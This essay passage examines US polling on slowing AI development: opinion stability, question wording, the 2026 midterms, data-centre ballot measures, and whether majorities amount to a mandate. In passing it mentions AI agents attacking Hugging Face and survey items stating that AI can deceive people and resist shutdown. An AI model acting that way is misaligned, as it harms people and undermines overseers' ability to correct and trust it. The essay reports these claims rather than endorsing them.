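The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed a University of Michigan study that had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, yet their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had really been changing their minds, the changes should have built up and made the 1960 answers harder to predict. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on the question and that the others answered as if tossing a coin.

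People will even give opinions about things that don't exist. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about an invented "Public Affairs Act", and about a third took a position on it.

Converse's method can also be applied to opinions about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its report, gives the correlations between their first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them at all. The correlation was 0.64 for whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative, and 0.55 for whether people supported new data centres in their area.

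To put these numbers in Converse's terms, suppose that a share f of people have fixed opinions and give the same answer each time, that everyone else answers at random, and that both groups have the same average and spread of answers. The correlation between the two interviews then equals f, because the random answers add nothing to it. On that model, 64% of people had a fixed expectation about AI's impact and 36% were guessing. These shares cover only the 1,089 people who gave an answer both times, so they leave out those who said they didn't know.

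But the model exaggerates how many people make up their answers. Annenberg also asked respondents how often they had used AI in the past month, and those reports were about as steady as their expectations about AI, with a correlation of only 0.66. Under the model, a third of Americans would have made up answers about their own habits, which is absurd. Some people must have used AI more or less than before, and others may have hesitated between "a few times" and "many times". Opinions also change, and people hesitate between answers when reporting them. The political scientist Christopher Achen made a similar point against Converse in 1975, arguing that vague questions could account for much of the instability.

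Annenberg didn't ask about pace. In the polls that did, the share who answered "too slow" limits how many respondents could have been guessing. If some AP-NORC respondents had no view and picked at random from "too fast", "about right" and "too slow", a third of them would have landed on each answer. Only 8% of all respondents said "too slow", so at most 24% could have picked at random, and they could account for at most 8 points of the 64% who said "too fast". At least 56% of respondents must have chosen "too fast" for some other reason. Pew's figures allow even less guessing, because only 2% said "too slowly".

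Pew's result also suggests that when people can't say they're unsure, those without a view mostly choose "about right" or "too slow." The answers AP-NORC reported add up to 99%, so almost everybody took a position, while 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure. Yet the "too fast" share was nearly the same in both polls, at 64% and 63%. "About right" was 8 points lower in Pew's survey and "too slow" was 6 points lower. The surveys were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough.

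People are much more often unsure about detailed questions. YouGov found that 11% of respondents were unsure whether AI needs more regulation, but 30% were unsure whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws. When Annenberg asked in February and March whether federal or state government should take the lead, 33% didn't know. If pollsters asked whether a pause should cover systems above a certain amount of computing power, more respondents would probably have no real opinion than when asked whether AI is moving too fast.

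### Answers from whatever comes to mind

Even people who aren't guessing may not have a settled opinion. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people have half-formed and often conflicting thoughts about an issue. When interviewed, they answer from whichever thoughts come to mind, perhaps because of a recent news story or the previous question. They answer sincerely, but might have answered differently if asked a different question on a different day.

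Americans have conflicting thoughts about AI. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an Ipsos poll in which 63% agreed that AI products made them nervous and 63% expected to use AI more in future, so at least 26% said both. Annenberg found that 57% expected AI to help medical research, but only 17% expected it to be good for the country overall. Someone who had just been thinking about cancer treatment might well give a more favorable answer than someone who had just been thinking about jobs.

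A nurse can reasonably look forward to better diagnoses from AI and still want the companies to slow down. When people hold both views, a pollster can shift the result in either direction by choosing which one to bring to mind.

If Zaller is right, opinion should also move when the news gives people new things to think about. That happened with data centres, where opposition to local construction rose from 49% to 61% in about four months in Annenberg's surveys. Opposition rose by about the same amount among people who took part in both waves, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the change. Opinion on AI's pace moved much less. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company heads called for a slowdown in September, yet AP-NORC's figure for late September was within a point of Pew's for February. Perhaps most people had already decided that AI was moving quickly,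 and the news only gave them another reason to think so.

Zaller also expected people to take cues from politicians they trust, so Trump's opposition to a slowdown is a useful test. AP-NORC began interviewing ten days after Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, as did 76% of Democrats. Labow reports no earlier figure, so Trump may have persuaded some Republicans, but most had not adopted his view.

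Party divisions on AI are still weaker than on most issues. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various policies better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points, the smallest of any issue it tested. The gap on immigration was 75 points. This may only be because AI is new and the parties haven't yet told their voters what to think. If they take opposite sides, the current bipartisan majority could shrink.

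### Agreement bias and descriptions

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, out of politeness or to finish faster. This is called agreement bias, or acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave a classic demonstration in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group whether they agreed with the reverse. A majority of each group agreed.

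Agreement bias appears in polls on slowing AI too. In 2023 researchers found that 71% of Americans supported government regulation that slows AI development. When they asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed it. The figures add up to 108%, and the extra 8 points can only come from the wording or the sample. A correction of that size would still leave a clear majority for slower development, but it would matter if opinion were more evenly split. The bias may well have inflated support for the separate policies in the Future of Life Institute's poll, where people could say yes to one after another.

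People's tendency to agree with statements can't explain the answers on pace, because those questions offered "too fast" and "too slow" as alternatives. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) also avoids this problem, by having people choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve their lives and one about its risks to their quality of life, including lost jobs and lost privacy. The share who chose the risks grew between 2020 and 2026.

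The descriptions in a poll can also influence people's answers. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told respondents that such systems would be able to "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations", and that many AI researchers believed the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. Few Americans would have had those possibilities in mind if a pollster had just asked about AI. The description did give both sides, saying that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". It may also have helped people answer a question that would otherwise have meant little to them. But the result reflects the opinions of people who had just read that description, unlike the rest of the public.

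In 2023, the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked some people a short question about the pace of AI development and others a more detailed version. In both groups, 72% wanted to slow AI down, but the share who wanted to speed it up was 8% with the short version and 15% with the detailed one. This is only one experiment, from a time when AI was much less capable, but it suggests that the majority for slowing down doesn't depend on keeping the question short.

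### What people would give up

When pollsters ask only whether AI is moving too fast, respondents don't have to weigh the possible losses from a slowdown, such as delayed medicines or lower economic growth. They might answer differently if they did. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about half also said this about promoting innovation. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

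Some pollsters mention a downside of slowing AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities still favored caution when the pollsters named a benefit of moving faster, but the questions didn't say how large that benefit would be. Neither pollster asked, for example, whether respondents would accept a slowdown that delayed a cancer treatment by three years.

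The best trade-off test so far is a conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents considered AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each field. They then compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, choosing one from each pair and rating both from 1 to 7. Each proposal gave priority to either innovation or safety, put either government or technology companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. These features varied randomly and independently, which let the researchers measure how much each one affected the choice.

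People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This was the largest effect, about four times that of who was in charge or of the level at which the rules applied. The preference for safety was especially strong in the United States, Britain and Germany.

The 12 points are an average effect on people's choices, not a share of the population, so they can't be compared directly with the 64% who say AI is moving too fast. Still, they suggest a preference that other features of a policy could sometimes outweigh. The ratings also help explain the Future of Life Institute's results. Even the less popular features had average ratings above 4, the midpoint of the scale. People seem to approve of most policies when they rate them one at a time, and they reveal their priorities only when they have to choose.

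None of the proposals for regulating AI that Lundgren and Tallberg tested would explicitly slow it. A closer test of the demand version would use the same method but vary the length of a delay, its effect on growth or medicine, and how much it reduces risk. The results could show how long a delay people would accept for a given gain in safety, which matters far more to a government than whether people want safety.

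### Why the direction still counts

Advocates can reply that opinion on AI has leaned the same way for years, regardless of who conducted the poll. Pew has repeatedly asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Over the same five years, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. Pew rotates the order of those two answers, so the result doesn't depend on which one people see first.

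Pollsters with different sponsors, methods and wordings find far more people on the side of caution, including majorities in both parties on pace and regulation. Pure non-attitudes wouldn't produce this pattern. If most people were answering at random, concern and excitement would attract similar numbers, and small changes in a question would often reverse the result.

The public mood on AI can shift by several points in a year, and during 2026 it shifted toward caution. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years before they cooled in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Quinnipiac asked a similar question about people's day-to-day lives, and the share who expected more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% in about a year.

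Polls that lean the same way every year show that people aren't answering at random, but those people may not have thought much about the question. If most people associate AI with lost jobs and films about rogue machines, they will give pollsters much the same answers each year. Using AI doesn't seem to remove the worry, though. Rutgers University found that 48% of people who use AI daily were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans.

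Consistency also doesn't show how strongly people feel. YouGov found that 48% wanted AI "much more regulated" and 27% wanted it only somewhat more regulated, so strong support for regulation was more common than mild support. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share who strongly opposed a data centre in their area rose from 31% to 44%. The questions about pace don't record this difference in strength, so someone who is very worried about superintelligence and someone who is mildly annoyed by a chatbot can both say that AI is moving too fast and count equally in the 64%.

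## When does majority opinion amount to a mandate?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and within days people who wanted AI restrained were saying that voters had asked for it. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the columnist Casey Newton wrote that the party had a mandate to rein in frontier AI labs and data centres. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails. The AI researcher David Krueger went further in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), saying that voters wanted a pause on AI itself. These are different policies, and voters can't easily have authorised all of them with the same ballots.

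### Why many political scientists doubt mandates

People have long been quick to talk of mandates after an election. The Monkey Cage's *Does Obama Have a “Mandate”?* (2008) counted 204 news stories containing the words "Obama", "election" and "mandate" soon after Barack Obama won the presidency in November 2008.

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988), later published as "Myth of the Presidential Mandate", that nearly all claims to a presidential mandate are empty. Dahl accepts that a presidential election gives the winner legal authority and shows which candidate the most voters preferred. People who believe in mandates add that a majority chose the winner for their policies, which should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees. But an election result doesn't show why people voted as they did, and if they had other reasons,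 the winner's policies have no special claim to prevail.

An election result can be badly misleading. Suppose parties A and B disagree about prices, a war and AI. Each voter cares equally about all three and votes for the party they agree with on more issues.

| Share of voters | Agree on prices with | Agree on the war with | Agree on AI with | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | B | A | A | A |
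| 20% | A | B | A | A |
| 20% | A | A | B | A |
| 40% | B | B | B | B |

A party can win 60% of the vote even if 60% of voters agree with its opponent on every issue. It could then cite its landslide as support for an AI policy that most voters oppose. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Voters also care about some issues far more than others, which makes the result an even worse guide to their views on the issues they care about least.

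Surveys can help identify a mandate because pollsters can ask people why they voted as they did. Stanley Kelley, whose book *Interpreting Elections* Dahl draws on, thought that surveys made it possible in principle to establish a mandate, but he found little evidence of one when he checked. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 both won landslides, and large majorities of the voters who cared about certain issues favored the winner's policies on them. But no more than 21% of respondents gave any one of those policies as a reason to like the winner or his party. In 1980 Ronald Reagan won just under 51% of the vote, and many of his voters mainly wanted Jimmy Carter out of office.

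Dahl argues that an election gives the winners the "legitimate authority, right, and opportunity" to seek their policies by constitutional means, but doesn't entitle them to say that the people have commanded those policies. He applies this to majorities in Congress as well as to presidents. On his account, Trump's victory in 2024 gave him the authority to decide AI policy within the law, but it was not in itself a mandate for what he decided. The same is true of the Democrats who won in 2026.

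### When politicians act as if they had a mandate

Politicians may still behave as though voters had given them an instruction. After Barry Goldwater lost heavily to Lyndon Johnson in 1964, Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, worked with Johnson to pass laws. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *how mandates can matter* (2015), Dirksen thought this was his duty and, after such a loss, also in his political interest.

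In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson looked for the same behaviour across Congress after the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, which politicians and journalists widely took to be mandates. After each one, many members voted further in the direction of the supposed mandate than they usually did, then drifted back within months. Dahl considered the 1980 mandate a myth, but many members acted on it.

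Something similar may be happening with AI. Newsroom America mentions a prediction by Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, that a bill regulating frontier models will pass in the first months of 2027. If enough members of Congress believe that voters demanded such a law, they may pass it whether or not voters did. A slowdown would then seem somewhat legitimate, at least for a while. But Congress's belief couldn't justify the claim that governments *ought* to slow AI because the public chose it.

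### A test with five parts

Dahl's and Kelley's objections suggest five conditions that a majority should meet before anyone calls it a mandate:

1. Someone put a specific policy to the public.
2. The public heard what the policy would cost.
3. People chose it knowingly.
4. They ranked it high enough to affect their votes.
5. Someone asked a body with authority to act.

Kelley wrote that the voters' message must be "specific enough to be directive". A government told only to slow AI down wouldn't know whether to cap computing power, license companies or negotiate a treaty. The drawbacks matter too, because people who support a policy they believe has none haven't agreed to accept them.

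Stating the drawbacks isn't enough if few people take them in. Support that survives a campaign in which opponents make their case is one sign that people have chosen knowingly. This is close to Kelley's requirement that voters' views be stable.

The condition about ranking applies mainly to elections, where people choose a bundle of policies. A referendum separates one policy from the rest, so voters can decide on it even if they care more about other things. Finally, a mandate is an instruction, so somebody has to be able to carry it out.

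Polls on slowing AI fall well short of this. The pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll was fairly specific, but the question didn't include any downside, and respondents weren't instructing anyone to act. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The downside in that question is slower development, which is a benefit to people who already want AI slowed.

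### How AI ranked in the midterms

The November elections are a better place to look for a mandate because voters were choosing people who could act. How highly voters ranked AI depends heavily on how pollsters asked.

When people could give only one answer, very few chose AI. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that 1% said AI drove their vote, making it "literally the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

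A larger share of people named AI when they could choose several issues. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults in October which issues were among the most important for their vote. The economy came first with 85%, followed by the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%), while 35% named AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues, but almost two-thirds left AI out.

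Exit polls produced a much larger number. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports one in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats the exit polls as proof that data centres mattered, and argues that the 3% in the NBC poll understates how much. Voters' main worry about data centres is higher electricity bills, so some of the anger appears in polls as concern about prices.

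Where voters opposed data centres because of electricity prices, the 2026 elections are weaker evidence of a mandate on frontier AI, since cheaper electricity would satisfy those voters. Voters can also call an issue a major factor without it having changed their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but that most Republicans opposed one too and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

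Even commentators who favour regulation are cautious about how much AI influenced the election. Hiscott and Hendrycks say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that this was not "the AI election" and that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. He expects the new Congress to regulate AI because of who won, which is consistent with Dahl's argument.

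### What the candidates promised

Candidates ran against the AI industry, but their best-known promises and attacks were about data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat from Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran ads that called the incumbent senator "Data Center Darline". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions on data centres in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. None of these campaigns centred on a proposal to slow the development of frontier models, with a limit that voters could accept or reject.

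Voters also had no clear choice between the parties on AI safety. Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) shows that the average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A voter who wanted frontier AI slowed couldn't count on either party's candidates to agree.

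Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. We can't infer much about voters' views on AI from this without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. Trump's unpopularity hurt Republicans regardless of their views on AI.

Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres by then, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to run such ads. Voters could have cared about data centres under either explanation, but neither supports reading a specific instruction into the result.

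### The votes on data centres

The clearest public decisions on 3 November were local. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. Reason, however, reports that opponents lost two.

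Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed construction. Nine of these 40 votes were non-binding, including seven in Illinois.

Judged as local decisions, many of the binding measures nearly pass the five-part test. Bonatesta reports that voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any very large development, such as one that would draw over 20 megawatts of power. That policy is specific, and the city can enforce it. The people who voted would also bear much of the loss in jobs and tax revenue.

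However, a vote on local data center construction is weak evidence of what people think about frontier AI, partly because of the reasons they had for their votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about water, electricity, noise, land and strain on the grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility costs and pollution. Someone with those concerns could vote for a ban and still want AI to advance as fast as possible, as long as the data centers were built elsewhere.

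A local ban also doesn't determine what companies may develop. They can build in another state or country, and many data centres do work unrelated to frontier models. When Buchanan told focus groups that data centres help run GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine.

Finally, the 41 places aren't a representative sample of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and communities usually hold such votes where a project or an organised opposition already exists. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, warned against treating these votes as a national mandate, since some regions want the investment.

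Krueger's interpretation has some support, though. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the data centres, and Mamo heard from voters who felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Some people probably voted against a data centre because it was the only part of the AI industry on their ballot, but we can't tell how many from the results.

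The local votes might still slow AI. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity. Thousands of decisions about wells and electricity bills could then slow frontier development without anyone voting on frontier development itself.

### Earlier votes on halting a technology

A few electorates have voted directly on whether to halt a technology. The American votes were advisory, but the Swiss votes were on popular initiatives, which amend the constitution if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve.

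| Vote | Proposal | Voted yes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, ten states, 1982 | Mutual US–Soviet freeze on nuclear weapons | About 60% | No freeze |
| Switzerland, 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants | 54.5% | Moratorium until 2000 |
| Switzerland, 1990 | Phase-out of nuclear power | 47.1% | No phase-out at the time |
| Switzerland, 1998 | Bans on genetically modified animals and on releasing modified organisms | 33.3% | No bans, but a stricter law later |
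| Switzerland, 2005 | Five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops and livestock in farming | 55.7% | Moratorium, which parliament kept extending |

The nuclear freeze resembles a pause on frontier AI more than the others do, because it depended on a rival power stopping too. Supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. About seven in ten Americans supported this in polls. President Reagan campaigned against it, arguing that it would lock in Soviet advantages. The freeze still passed in nine of the ten states that voted on it in 1982, losing only in Arizona, but it won just 52% in California. Support had survived the campaign, though by a smaller margin than the national polls suggested.

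The states had no power over nuclear weapons, so the decision was up to Congress and the president. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, and the Senate blocked a freeze that autumn by 58 to 40. In 1984 the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze, and Reagan beat him in 49 states with nearly 59% of the vote. If 70% of 1984 voters still favoured a freeze, at least 29% (70 + 59 − 100) favoured it and voted for Reagan. Dahl points out that Democrats won 52% of the House vote in the same election, so the result wasn't a clear endorsement of Reagan's policies either.

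The freeze therefore failed on ranking and authority, even though it was specific and popular. Reagan later negotiated with the Soviet Union and in 1987 signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves.

Swiss voters accepted a temporary nuclear moratorium and rejected a permanent phase-out on the same day in September 1990, after the same campaign. Without good polling from before the campaign, it is hard to say how much support either proposal lost during it, but an earlier vote gives some idea of the trend. In 1984, two years before the Chernobyl disaster, only 45% had voted to build no more nuclear plants.

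The moratorium changed policy but required little sacrifice, because the backers of the most advanced project, at Kaiseraugst near Basel, had already given up. When campaigners asked for an extension in 2003, 58% of voters refused. After another nuclear disaster, at Fukushima in 2011, voters in 2017 accepted an energy law that banned new plants, part of what they had refused in 1990.

Switzerland's 1998 vote on genetic engineering is the clearest case of support that didn't last. Earlier polls had suggested a much closer contest, but two-thirds of voters rejected the proposed bans. During the campaign, companies and scientists had warned that the bans would drive research and jobs out of the country, which has a large pharmaceutical industry. The proposal still had some effect, because the government and parliament had promised stricter rules as an alternative, and a new law on gene technology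 took effect in 2004.

The 2005 proposal was much narrower. It covered farming, exempted research and would expire after five years. It led in the polls, kept that lead and won in every canton, although the government opposed it. Again, the measure required little sacrifice, since Swiss farmers weren't growing genetically modified crops commercially and many of their customers didn't want them.

In these four votes, Swiss voters approved both temporary halts and rejected both open-ended prohibitions. Four votes in one country can't establish a rule, and economic cost may explain the results just as well as duration. The proposals that passed stopped things hardly anyone was about to do, while those that failed threatened existing power stations and laboratories. A pause on frontier AI would be temporary, like the proposals that passed, but it would interrupt one of the largest investment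 booms in American history, so its supporters would probably face a campaign more like that of 1998.

### Is the test too strict?

Advocates of a slowdown can reply that hardly any policy meets all five conditions. According to Kelley's evidence, Johnson had no mandate for his programme in 1964. Congress still created Medicare the following year, and few people now call that decision illegitimate.

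Current US policy on AI fails the mandate test too. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody asked Americans to approve a race to superintelligence or told them what harm it might do. Trump won just under half of the popular vote, and AI was hardly an issue in the campaign. Demanding a mandate for slowing AI but not for pressing ahead applies the test to only one side.

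Defenders of the status quo can find some support in the theory of mandates. Under Kelley's account, governments shouldn't undertake major innovations, except in emergencies, until the electorate has had a chance to consider them. A national halt to AI development would be such an innovation, while the companies' work is private and so falls outside the rule. Advocates of a halt can answer that the emergency exception applies, or that technology can change a country more than most laws do. The permission version of the argument in effect extends Kelley's rule from governments to companies.

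Even without a mandate, Congress could slow frontier AI in 2027 under the ordinary authority Dahl describes, and its members could cite the polls as one good reason among others. They couldn't claim that voters had ordered the law or that its opponents were defying the people, just as Trump's supporters can't claim this about his AI policy.

A real mandate for a slowdown would be hard to get in the United States, which has no national referendum. The closest alternative is a ballot initiative in California, where voters can pass binding laws and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters, though a federal law could override the result. Otherwise, a presidential candidate would have to campaign on a pause, state how long it would last and what the country would give up for it, and win. Even then, by Kelley's standard, a survey would have to show that many of the winner's supporters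 had the pause in mind when they voted.

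## Would people who studied the question still want AI slowed?

People can't knowingly choose a policy on a subject they know nothing about, and most people have never studied frontier AI. Premise 4 of the argument is that they would still want a slowdown if they did. Researchers have tested parts of this premise by comparing people who know more about AI with people who know less, measuring how people's answers change after they receive information, and convening minipublics. The results suggest that informed people want strong rules for AI. It is much less clear whether they also want it slowed, because researchers have rarely asked them.

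### Do people who know more worry more?

The Future of Life Institute's poll tested respondents' knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette, the consultancy that ran the poll, listed 16 abilities and asked when, if ever, AI would have each one. About 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, and 15% got seven or fewer. The better people did on the test, the more cautious they were about superhuman AI.

| View of superhuman AI | High scorers | Middle scorers | Low scorers |
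|---|---|---|---|
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Possible loss of control is a good reason not to develop it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Never develop it, or only once it is safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |

The groups differ in more than knowledge, which weakens the apparent support for premise 4. Among the high scorers, almost half were 55 or older and 53% had a college education. Among the low scorers, over a third were under 35 and 78% had no college education. The people who wanted superhuman AI forbidden or delayed were also older than average. Age could explain some of the gap, and the published figures don't adjust for it.

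Another problem is that the test partly measures the worry about losing control of AI that it seems to explain. Two of the right answers were that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. Fewer than half of the respondents knew either. Someone with 11 right answers on the other 14 questions needed only one of these two to become a high scorer, and people who have heard about AI resisting shutdown are likely to worry about losing control of it.

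Low scorers may also have cared less about the whole subject. Only 68% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. But lack of interest can't be the whole explanation, because on superhuman AI the two groups differed more over risks than over benefits. High scorers were on average about 25 points more likely than low scorers to accept each of six risks as a good reason against development, and 8 points more likely to accept each of six benefits as a good reason for it.

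People who merely describe themselves as knowledgeable lean the other way. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of people who use AI every day. Most high scorers said they had only a basic or working knowledge. Some self-described experts may overrate themselves, while others may understand the technology far better than a 16-question test can show. Self-described experts are also more likely to earn a living from AI. The poll doesn't show whether they like AI because they know it well or learned about it because they liked it.

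An immediate pause was the second most popular policy among low scorers but ranked below the top three among high scorers, who gave more support to drug-style rules, slow and heavily regulated development, and software-style rules. Bryson Gillette published only how each group ranked the policies, so a pause may still have had more support among high scorers than among low scorers.

### What changes when people hear the arguments

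An experiment can separate the effect of learning from the differences between people who learn and people who don't. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. They randomly assigned the headlines, so age and education can't explain the differences in participants' answers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which worried them much more to begin with.

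Information can therefore change what people think about the most serious risks of AI. But reading a few headlines is much less than studying the question, and each group saw only one kind of headline.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes in March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average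 rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

This could mean that learning the arguments makes people more worried, but people who already knew the subject well arrived with much the same estimates as the newcomers. If the arguments had a lasting effect, those who already knew them should have arrived more worried. Perhaps the effect fades, or people later learn counterarguments that offset it. Or perhaps only unusually worried newcomers chose to attend a talk with that title. The audience was very worried from the start compared with AI specialists, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%.

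Kestin and Soares say people may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The survey included no question about a pause, and someone who thinks catastrophe is likely may still think a pause would fail.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave a more balanced briefing to the 1,202 US adults it surveyed in July and August 2025. Unlike most poll respondents, they read a briefing on each proposal and then the strongest arguments for and against it, which experts from both sides had reviewed. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found large majorities for precaution: 79% wanted AI programs that make decisions about matters such as health care or loans to pass a government test before release, and 78% wanted the government to have the power to audit such programs.

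In the same survey, 74% wanted the United States to work for an international treaty banning the development and use of weapons that fire autonomously. Such a treaty comes closer to a prohibition on frontier AI, because it would restrain a technology that rival powers are also pursuing. But banning autonomous weapons wouldn't mean giving up a possible cancer treatment, as banning frontier AI might. The published results include only the answers people gave after the briefing, so we can't tell how much the briefing changed their minds.

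### How a deliberative poll works

People who only read arguments miss the chance to hear, in discussion, what a policy would mean for someone unlike themselves. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s to measure considered opinion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that average opinion fairly often changes substantially in these polls, and that participants learn measurable amounts. Members of opposing parties can also move closer on complicated policy questions.

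The largest deliberative poll on AI took place in October 2023, when Stanford University and Meta consulted people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how it worked:

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 people and asked who would be interested in taking part. About a third said yes.
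2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and put another 1,502 in a control group.
3. The participants received a briefing on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee had checked the material.
4. They discussed the proposals in small groups by video over a weekend. Software ran the meetings, giving people turns to speak and nudging those who stayed silent.
5. Each group agreed on questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answered them.
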